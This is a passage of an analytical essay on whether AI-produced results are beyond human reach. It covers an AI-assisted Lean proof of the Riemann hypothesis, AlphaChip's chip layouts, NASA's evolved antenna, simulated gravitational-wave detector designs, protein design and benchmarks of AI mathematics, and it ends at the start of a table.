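Alpöge says he chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the finish. He also says Claude made tens of contributions as surprising as the √X chain. This is one person's account of working with his employer's product, and it doesn't show whether he could have finished without Claude or whether Claude could have started the work on its own.

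In the summer, Claude got a partial result with encouragement but no expert guidance, whereas it got the whole proof when a number theorist chose the direction. The comparison is rough because Alpöge used an internal model, which may have been stronger, and had OpenAI's result to build on. Torres mentions that Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Famous problems may still need an expert to choose the route, but testing this would require giving the same model the problem with and without Alpöge's guidance.

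### Who deserves the credit?

Two months earlier, mathematicians had argued over credit for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth flow of an incompressible fluid in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the problem. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about his progress with Alpöge and his dealings with OpenAI.

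Buckmaster and Alpöge built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Tao (2026) places that approach in the wider effort to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The method starts with a flow and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying waves. The slower parts of the flow amplify each new wave exponentially, until it dominates just before the blow-up. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa needed an external force that wasn't completely smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge made it smooth for several fluid equations, with what Tao calls "significant AI input". They had spent weeks rewriting the arguments for human readers, but events forced them to publish much earlier than planned.

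De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, say that OpenAI's announcement started a debate about what humans and machines had each contributed. Buckmaster called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. But a lead of a few hours is very weak evidence about human ability. The earlier papers are better evidence, because they show that people were making progress with a promising approach. Both teams then used AI for the last steps, so nobody can say how long people would have taken without it.

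The Riemann hypothesis was different because no group of mathematicians was known to be close to a proof. The argument was about whether Alpöge should have published at all. The Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad told the New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagreed. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, written under the name Persiflage (2026), he asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead.

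Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book off the shelf in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book. He later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted that he didn't know how to judge the achievement. The comparison has the same weakness as the example of the clerk who writes out every possible formula, since the achievement lies in finding the right book. Calegari also doubts that anyone can tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill and how much from better models and more computing power.

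### Does unreadable mean beyond human?

Even if no one can read a proof, a person might still have been able to find it. The length of a proof depends on how it is written, and this one got much shorter within a week.

| Version | Date (2026) | Lines of Lean, including comments |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | 20 November | 17.5 million |
| The same code after trimming by the Lean community | 26 November | 13.7 million |
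| Readable rewrite | 25 November | 478,000 |
| Compact rewrite | 25 November | 113,000 |

Jay describes one project that automatically removed everything the final theorems don't use, but this cut the code by only about 8% and left a version that wouldn't compile. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the two rewrites with Claude. The compact one has about 76,000 lines without comments and blank lines, roughly 200 times fewer than the original. Rubinstein checked it too and found that it proves exactly the same five theorems.

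A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to read the original and about four weeks to read the compact version. Nobody would understand the proof at that speed, but the comparison shows how much of the apparent impossibility of reading it came from the way it was written.

Torres reports that Alpöge said he released only Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge also expected the argument to be "massively simplified", probably very soon. Jay estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This figure is rough because Jay got it by scaling down the 250,000 pages in proportion to the code.

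Fermat's Last Theorem is a more useful comparison. Buzzard mentions that Anthropic's Lean proof of it had 13 million lines, while Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, had proved it in about 130 journal pages in 1995. Those pages rely on a great deal of earlier work, which the Lean version has to include. The Riemann proof is similar. According to Jay, only 6.6% of the original code is the final argument, and the rest builds the tools for it. So the length of the code doesn't rule out a proof that a human could find.

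People also write proofs that are much too long. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini needed 500 pages for a nearly complete proof that there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six. The classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians completed without AI, takes up well over 10,000 pages. Probably nobody has read them all, but different people wrote and understood different parts.

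The Riemann proof may not shrink much further without a new idea. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, found that more than 2,000 further changes to the readable version had left its length almost the same and removed only 1.5% of the statements that the theorem depends on. Dehaye, who was working on his own shorter version with AI agents when the rewrites appeared, thinks the effort is stuck and needs a bigger step, though two days is a short time to judge whether progress has stalled. If the shortest possible proof is thousands of pages long, that would be some evidence that a single person couldn't have found it, but there is no known way to determine the shortest length.

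A better argument that the proof is far from human reach is the amount of mathematics it uses. Tao's first impression was that it needs the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few if any people know all of that well, so one person is less likely to have found the proof, as with the four conditions that Thomas Bloom listed for the unit distance problem. This is weaker evidence that a team of specialists couldn't have found it, because each would have to know only part of the mathematics, provided that someone thought of combining the parts.

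Timothy Gowers's test would measure how long a hint experts need to find the proof. Three possible hints are already public: imitate Stepanov, use theta lifts in place of multiplicity, and make the chain √X long. Number theorists could try to reconstruct the proof from these alone, provided they haven't studied the Lean code or the guides to it.

### Alessandro Masullo's manuscript

Another proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement, in a manuscript of about 940 pages by Alessandro Masullo, a former student of Conrad's. Masullo was supposed to spend a year at Stanford polishing it before any announcement, but Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released it early because of Alpöge's proof. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) described it as "all human, with no AI" and said that Conrad had studied it for months.

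theHigherGeometer (2026), who has worked extensively on related material, thought the proof's last appendix, which is about 100 pages long, could be massively shortened because much of it was standard.

About eight hours after releasing the manuscript, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Calegari had doubted the manuscript from the start, but he was wary of these reports because ChatGPT often objects strongly to errors that are easy to fix. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that about ninety people and their AI agents have since translated the manuscript into Lean and found 293 statements that are false as printed. Many of those may be slips that Masullo could correct, but the project also showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

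If a step is equivalent to the hypothesis, proving it is in principle as hard as proving the hypothesis. The manuscript therefore doesn't prove the theorem unless Masullo can justify that step separately. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

If Masullo or others repaired the manuscript without AI and without ideas from Claude's proof, they would refute the claim that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was beyond human reach. The difference between the two proofs wouldn't matter, because the claim is that people couldn't have produced anything as good. However, it would now be difficult to verify that the repair was purely human, because Claude's proof is public and AI models have already pointed out many of the places that need work.

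If the manuscript can't be repaired, the claim gains very little support, far less than it would lose if the repair succeeded. People have been failing to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so one more failed attempt adds little, and it doesn't show what others might have managed with another idea.

### From a correct proof to an understood one

Some philosophers doubt that Alpöge and Claude have produced a proof at all. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians value proofs because they are intelligible and shareable. In principle, you can go through a proof yourself and see why the theorem is true without trusting anyone else, but with 17 million lines of Lean, you have to trust the programs that checked them.

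Calegari's readers raised the classification of finite simple groups as a counterexample, because mathematicians accept it even though nobody understands all of it. This only partly answers De Toffoli and Duede, since whoever wrote each part of that proof understood it at the time. But checking by hand has a worse record than Lean, and De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians often overlook errors in long arguments.

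Yates takes nearly the opposite view, that this may be mathematics' "Move 37 moment", when people realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of human thinking. The Riemann proof is much stronger evidence of this than Move 37 was, because Lee Sedol's contemporaries could have played several other moves about as good, while nobody had another proof of the hypothesis. But a number theorist and an AI produced the proof together, so it doesn't show that AI has overtaken such partnerships, or even that AI could have found the proof alone.

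The two sides are mostly talking about different achievements. People wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true and why, and so far the proof has fully answered only the first question. No human had produced anything "as good" in the sense of equally certain, but many partial results by humans probably taught mathematicians more than the original code, which explains little.

In the lecture *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao treats digesting a proof as a separate stage from generating it. Digestion includes explaining, refereeing and publishing the proof. Its last part is canonicalization, when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", and Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process.

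Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how far people had got in understanding the proofs. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof that a frictionless fluid can blow up with no external force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same thing for the Navier–Stokes equations was readable only in a technical sense, but its strategy was clear and followed a route experts had expected. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

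People have since begun to explain the proof. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide for the zeta function. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and that bound from thirteen further statements. It proves none of them outright, so readers must still rely on Lean for the core of the argument. According to McBurnett, Rubinstein later wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has produced a 73-page account with Claude that lists the steps it assumes without proof.

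Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. McBurnett also says that the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number fields within ten days, assuming that three published theorems are correct. So the method is useful beyond the problem it came from, although AI did much of the extension too.

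In September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao worried that an AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. People often develop new methods while they are stuck, and they may stop trying once they have an answer. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also ended the best test of human reach, because mathematicians can still look for a shorter or more illuminating proof, but they now know that the hypothesis is true and that an approach like Stepanov's works.

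## Engineering designs: antennas, chip layouts and gravitational-wave detectors

Engineers judge a design by building or simulating it, measuring how well it works, and comparing it with another design. A claim that no human could have matched an AI's design therefore depends on which human design they compare it with and how much effort went into that design.

### NASA's bent-wire antenna

On 22 March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. They carried radio antennas that a computer program had evolved. Each antenna is a short wire that looks like a randomly bent paper clip.

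Hornby, Globus and colleagues say that designing antennas by hand takes a lot of time, labour and expert knowledge. With their method, an engineer chooses only the basic form, such as a single wire. The program generates many variants, simulates how each would send and receive radio waves, and scores it against the mission's requirements. It then alters and recombines the best ones and repeats the process, much as Ludi did with board games.

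Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two versions of the program, one that stored an antenna as a tree of building instructions and one that stored it as a list of numbers. They built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna, a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound into a spiral. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of evolved antennas had an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's.

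The antenna's odd shape adds nothing to this evidence, because the useless antennas the program tried along the way would have looked just as strange. The program scored designs on radio performance, not neatness, so nothing in the search favoured straight lines or right angles.

The shape also changed with the task. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that their earlier antenna had four symmetrical arms. Then NASA changed the launch vehicle, which put the satellites into a much lower orbit and changed what the antenna had to do. Within a month, the team had evolved a single-wire design.

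The measurements support the claim Lohn, Hornby and Linden made when they entered the antenna for the Humies, that it was human-competitive. They are much weaker evidence that it was beyond human reach, because the comparison was with one antenna from one contractor, who had to meet a specification and had no reason to improve the design further. Nobody seems to have asked a second group of engineers to beat the evolved antenna.

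### Arranging the blocks on a chip

A large chip can have millions of small components, called standard cells, and several hundred much bigger blocks, called macros, many of which hold memory. Engineers have to decide where each macro goes. A poor arrangement needs longer wires, which slow down signals and use more power.

To estimate the length of wire that a group of components needs, engineers take the smallest rectangle containing all the points to be connected and add its width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), this gives 3 + 4 = 7. They then add up the estimates for all the connections on the chip. Moving one macro changes many of these estimates at once, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best arrangement.

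In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a new approach in the journal *Nature*. Google now calls it AlphaChip. A neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid, and a simpler method then positions clusters of standard cells. The network learns by trial and error to get the lowest possible value of

wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Here density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is. This score is only a stand-in for the chip's real wire length, power use and timing, which engineers can't measure until commercial software has placed the individual cells and routed the wires.

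The *Nature* paper claimed that the method took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The evidence came from five blocks of Google's own AI processor, the TPU.

One public comparison suggests the gain was mainly in speed. According to CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement*, AlphaChip needed less than 24 hours for a TPU layout that would take an engineer six to eight weeks. AlphaChip's layout had 3% shorter wires, but it broke 23 more of the rules a layout has to satisfy before manufacture.

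### Unknown engineers and unnamed tools

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) points out that the *Nature* paper didn't describe the human designers' qualifications or how much effort they put in. Google never released the five TPU blocks, so nobody outside the company could try to improve on the human layouts. The six-hour figure also excluded the time spent training the network on 20 other blocks.

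Google could have tested AlphaChip on public designs as well. Patrick Madden, who has worked on benchmarks for chip placement, told Communications of the ACM that everybody in the field has secrets. Companies run private tests, then compare results on public designs.

Markov's objection about commercial software matters more to the question of human reach. The *Nature* paper said that human experts did better than the commercial tools of the time but gave no figures. If one of those tools could already beat the experts, a layout better than the experts' would not be beyond the reach of an engineer who had the tool.

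Another criticism came from Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, who tried to reproduce Google's results. They found that Google's code grouped the standard cells into clusters using starting positions from a commercial tool's rough layout, which the *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned. In their tests, these positions improved important measurements by 7 to 10%, so some of the credit seemed to belong to the commercial tool.

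That criticism is now much weaker. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the neural network never receives the rough layout. When they left out the rough layout for one TPU block, the wires became about 1% shorter and the timing slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues later repeated their test with a newer version of AlphaChip, and this time the wires were 5% shorter without the rough layout.

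### Google's defence

Goldie and colleagues argue that the 2023 study tested a severely weakened version of their method. It was not trained on earlier chips, which they compare to testing a version of AlphaGo that had not been trained on any games of Go. It used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. Some runs stopped before the network had finished learning. The test chips also used 45- and 12-nanometre technology, whereas Google's used less than 7 nanometres.

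The objection about training is good, because testing an untrained network is weak evidence of how a trained one performs. On Ariane, a public processor design, an untrained network took 48 hours to approach what a trained one achieved in six. But Markov answers that Google had said in its instructions that reproducing the published results didn't require training on earlier chips, and that Google hadn't released the data for that training.

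Google's best evidence is a blind study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial tools, using only the final measurements. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, with 3 ties. It beat the other on 15 and lost on 1, with 4 ties. If AlphaChip and the first tool were equally good, a result at least as favourable to AlphaChip as 13 to 4 would occur about 2.5% of the time.

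Goldie and colleagues give no such count for human experts. They say only that AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the human experts and then the commercial tools. AlphaChip could have won nearly every time or been barely ahead. They also don't say how long the experts worked on their layouts.

Google has also manufactured chips with AlphaChip's layouts. It used 10 of the layouts in one TPU model, 15 in the next, 25 in the one after that and 7 in a general-purpose processor. Markov suggests that a company may use its own tool, even an inferior one, on blocks that hardly affect a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts.

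Their reply is partly convincing. Google's engineers are unlikely to have used so many of the layouts if they had thought them clearly worse than the alternatives. But a layout that is only as good as a human one can still be worth using if it takes a day to make instead of weeks.

In September 2023 the editors of *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that its claims were in question. They removed the note a year later and published an addendum by the Google team. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as saying that little needed correcting. Markov says the addendum didn't answer his main concerns, since its new results came from another block that Google hadn't released.

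Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own invention. They complain that Markov didn't disclose that he held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software, or that he had co-written one of the two critical studies his article relies on.

### A second test against human experts

Cheng and colleagues answered many of Google's objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They took the trained network that Google released in August 2024 and trained it further on each test chip, for twice as long as Google recommended. They used 256 processes to collect experience, and cited a paper by Google researchers as evidence that more processes would only have made the runs faster. They also added designs in 7-nanometre technology.

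There is good evidence that they ran AlphaChip properly. On the only test design Google has published, they scored 0.761, compared with 0.787 in Google's own runs (lower is better).

They compared AlphaChip with three alternatives. The first was a set of human layouts, each made in less than 12 hours by engineers at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and their own university. The second was a set made by a commercial tool from Cadence. The third was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but less and less often as the search goes on.

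The results for the 7-nanometre designs are below. The figures are wire lengths as a percentage of the human expert's, so lower is better.

| Design | Macros | AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Commercial tool | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 86 | 75 | 71 | 100 |
| BlackParrot | 220 | 136 | 111 | 94 | 100 |
| MemPool Group | 324 | 111 | 109 | 95 | 100 |

AlphaChip's layout had shorter wires than the human expert's only for Ariane, the smallest design. Even there, the expert's layout had better timing. Signals on its too-slow paths arrived late by a total of 82 nanoseconds, compared with 105 for AlphaChip's. On BlackParrot, the totals were 357 nanoseconds for the expert and 1,449 for AlphaChip.

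The results for the older technologies were similar. The human layouts had shorter wires, lower power use and better timing than AlphaChip's on both larger designs in all three technologies. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, but AlphaChip had better timing in six.

The BlackParrot result also shows why the choice of measure matters. The expert's layout scored 31% worse than AlphaChip's on the measure that AlphaChip tries to minimise, but in the finished design the expert's wires were 27% shorter and the signals were far less late. Anyone who compared only the scores would have wrongly concluded that AlphaChip was superhuman at this task.

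AlphaChip also needed much more computation. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot design, it used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for the commercial tool. These figures count one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, as Google's researchers did.

Goldie and colleagues had objected that Cheng's group compared AlphaChip with commercial software released years later, so the new study includes a 2019 version of the Cadence tool. On the 7-nanometre Ariane design, that version's wires were still 13% shorter than AlphaChip's. This is hard to reconcile with AlphaChip's clear wins over two commercial tools in 2020. But that comparison used different designs, and Goldie and colleagues don't name the tools, saying that standard licences forbid publishing such comparisons.

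### The layouts that Google hasn't released

Both sides could be right about the chips they tested. AlphaChip may have beaten Google's engineers on TPU blocks, which resemble the chips it had trained on, but could still lose to other engineers on other processors. The 7-nanometre designs in Cheng's study use an academic model of a manufacturing process, not a real one, so they may differ from TPU blocks in ways that affect the comparison. With only one human layout for each design, it is also hard to know how typical the experts were.

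Cheng and colleagues write that, as of November 2025, Google hadn't released all the data and code, and nobody else had published a successful reproduction. Other researchers have reproduced Cheng and colleagues' results for simulated annealing.

Google would be most likely to settle the matter by releasing the 20 TPU blocks from the blind study, along with the human experts' layouts and the time each one took. Outsiders could then measure AlphaChip's lead, run simulated annealing and current commercial tools on the same blocks, and invite other engineers to improve on the human layouts. If Google is unwilling to publish the details of a modern processor, it could still publish how often AlphaChip beat the human experts in the blind study, and by how much.

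Those figures could show that AlphaChip was better than particular engineers in 2020, but not that its layouts were beyond human reach. In Cheng's tests, an engineer who ran the commercial tool would have got shorter wires than AlphaChip on every design.

### Gravitational-wave detectors in simulation

The search for new gravitational-wave detectors used a stronger human baseline, but nobody has built any of the resulting designs. A gravitational wave is a ripple in space from a violent event such as the collision of two black holes. It stretches space slightly in one direction and squeezes it in another. The LIGO detectors in the United States look for this by sending laser light along two arms at right angles, each 4 kilometres long, and comparing the light that returns.

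*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; later published in *Physical Review X*) describes a search for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. Just ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, and each part also has adjustable properties, such as how much light it reflects.

Trying the arrangements one by one would take far too long, so the team turned the choice of layout into a problem of adjusting numbers. They started with a grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through is effectively absent, so changing the numbers can remove parts and produce a different layout. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 such numbers, and a 5 × 5 grid has 463.

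Their program, Urania, works in four steps:

1. It fills a pool with thousands of grids, many of them random.
2. It picks designs from the pool, usually good ones, and changes them slightly.
3. It adjusts the numbers in about 1,000 designs at once to make each as sensitive as possible, with penalties for unrealistic laser power.
4. It puts improved designs back in the pool, while other processes remove parts that make no difference.

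The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor, and found more than 50 designs that beat the human baseline.

That baseline was Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. A comparison with Voyager as planned would have been unfair, because its designers hadn't optimised it for each signal Urania targeted. The team therefore let a program adjust more than 50 of Voyager's properties for each target while keeping its basic layout. The table shows the largest improvement in sensitivity that Urania found at any frequency in each range.

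| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Compared with Voyager as planned | Compared with Voyager after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

Tuning Voyager in the same way removed most of the apparent advantage for the earliest black holes. The rest must come from a different layout, not just better settings.

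Sensitivity improves on average by a factor of 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for neutron-star mergers. Even a modest gain is valuable, because a detector that is twice as sensitive reaches twice as far in every direction and so covers eight times the volume of space. With an average gain of 4.1, physicists could expect to observe nearly 70 times as many neutron-star mergers.

All these figures come from a simulator, so they are only as accurate as the simulation. In early tests, the simulator checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, and Urania found designs that worked extremely well at those frequencies but poorly between them. The team then increased the number of frequencies checked to 100.

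Thermal noise was a more serious problem. The main comparison included laser and quantum noise, but not noise from thermal vibrations in the mirrors' coatings. When the team calculated this noise for three simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short distances between some mirrors. They redesigned these with distances of at least 5 metres, which helped, but the general-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full improvement at low frequencies.

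Some of the parts would also be hard to build or control. Several designs need two separate lasers to stay almost perfectly in step, which may be beyond current technology, although Krenn and colleagues suggest splitting one laser's light instead. According to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a few designs could become upgrades to existing detectors, but only after successful testing.

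### How well physicists understand the designs

Krenn and colleagues examined several of the best designs and explained three in detail. Most of those they examined have an unusual arrangement in which a separate laser feeds each arm and the beams meet at a beam splitter in the corner, whereas LIGO splits the light of one laser between its two arms. The two-laser arrangement responds to gravitational waves in the same way as LIGO's but can use weaker lasers. The general-purpose design has two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

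The supernova design sends light between two mirrors that weigh 10 grams each. The pressure of the light moves the mirrors, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew about this effect, called an "optical spring", and had applied it to LIGO's layout, but Krenn and colleagues consider this version a new generalisation.

The design for neutron-star mergers was the hardest of the three to follow, and the team had to give up half its sensitivity to get a version simple enough to explain. Physicists understand the main principles of a few designs, but Hanks, writing for the news site The Debrief, says that many of the tricks in the wider collection are still baffling.

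Krenn described such results as "super-human solutions" in a press release on the science news service idw. *Generative Optical Design*, from Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, contrasts about 10³⁰ possible configurations of a 5 × 5 grid with the ten or so basic layouts that people have explored in 60 years.

Physicists spent much of those 60 years getting the first detectors to work, and they had good reason to keep to layouts they understood. The unexplored layouts, like the empty cells in GAVEL's archive of board games, are therefore not evidence that people had tried and failed.

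Whether these designs were beyond human reach also depends on whether Urania counts as a tool. It adjusts the numbers with a method that mathematicians published in 1970 and has no neural network. Physicists designed the grid, the score and the penalties. If the human baseline is a specialist with conventional optimisation software, the designs were within human reach, because that is more or less how people found them. Klimesch, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, claims more cautiously that many good designs "may lie beyond the reach of human intuition alone".

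### Proteins tested in the laboratory

Laboratory tests avoid the weaknesses of a simulator, but they still need a human baseline. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised AI models to design proteins. A partner company, Onava, made and tested the proteins.

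In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped to choose which candidates to test. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) contrasts this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model.

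That comparison is weak because the success rate depends heavily on the target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target, 8, 5 and 3 for three others, and 1 for the last. A researcher could change the overall rate considerably by choosing different targets. A fair comparison would test both models on the same targets.

Another experiment started from existing antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise intruders. The models redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that attach to the target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still attached. They did the same for fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of the 272 new versions still attached. These rates are much higher, but the task is easier because the models start with a protein that already works.

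None of these experiments compared the models with protein engineers designing molecules for the same five targets or redesigning the same antibodies. The results therefore show that the models can produce working proteins with some specialised help, but not whether an expert would have done better or worse. Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a useful drug, which must be stable and safe and must not attach to other things.

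In an earlier project, in 2025, OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences redesigned proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells and compared them with the natural versions. According to oskarpearson's *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model*, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of the chemical signs of this change as the natural proteins. The effect is large, but evolution never selected the natural proteins for converting cells in a laboratory dish. A comparison with the best versions that biologists had engineered would better test whether the designs are beyond human reach.

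Such a trial would be affordable by the standards of OpenAI's past experiments. Protein engineers could receive the same five targets, a fixed amount of time and either conventional modelling software or the specialised AI models, depending on the human baseline being tested. A laboratory would then make and test everyone's designs without knowing who had produced them. If the true rates of attachment to the targets were 5% for the human designs and 10.9% for the AI's, testing about 330 designs from each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has already tested almost that many of its AI's designs.

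## From a remarkable artifact to a measured capability

A verified artifact shows that a system produced something once, with certain helpers and a certain budget. The system's capability also includes what it would do on other tasks of the same kind, how often it would succeed and what resources it would need.

### What a single success leaves out

Adamczewski and Bloom list five shortcomings in the evidence from announced AI proofs. They take the first four from Tao and add the fifth.

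1. Reporting bias: people announce successes and not failures.
2. Cost: they often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
3. Human help: outsiders can't tell how far mathematicians steered the system.
4. Contamination: much of the solution may already have been in the literature.
5. No comparison across models: different systems rarely attempt the same problems.

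On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published AI solutions to ten open problems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions from 12 problems would suggest a system that can solve most problems of that kind, whereas ten from 1,000 would mean a success rate of 1%.

Human help can be as simple as choosing which answer to submit. OpenAI entered a mathematics challenge called First Proof in February, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) discloses that people chose some of the company's entries as the best of a few attempts. Suppose a system solves a problem 20% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and an expert can always pick out a correct one, the success rate rises to 67%. Someone who saw only the chosen answers would overestimate the system's success rate on a single attempt by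 a factor of more than three.

### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI disclosed more on 6 October 2026, when it published hundreds of results at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of papers, which implies a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 45%, presumably for a different selection of problems.

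OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also reports that the average result took roughly three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. That average excludes time spent on problems the model failed to solve. If the model spent as long on each of those, the total was about 32 hours per result.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That leaves little room for human steering, although OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. OpenAI also said that the best-known result, a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, didn't come from its standard procedure. That proof is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, but the three-hour average doesn't show how long it took.

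About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. McBurnett downloaded the Lean files and found them internally consistent, but Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

The release corrects much of the reporting bias. It doesn't show whether another company's model would have solved the same problems, because nobody outside OpenAI can run its internal model and no other model attempted the whole list.

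### 68 problems at $300 each

The benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, run by the research group Epoch AI, gives every model the same problems and the same budget. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the open problems on his website, taking only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture to write a Lean proof or disproof, with limits of $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

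A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

With so few successes, the percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for two out of 68 runs from about 0.4% to 10%. A model with a true success rate of 4.3%, which is higher than Astra's score, would still solve none of the 68 about one time in twenty. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would solve both about a quarter of the time.

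The problems also overlap, which makes the uncertainty somewhat larger. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Another three are the possible answers to one question about colouring the plane, so proving any one would settle all three.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, less systematically and often with larger budgets. These are its successes, including those in the benchmark run:

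| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
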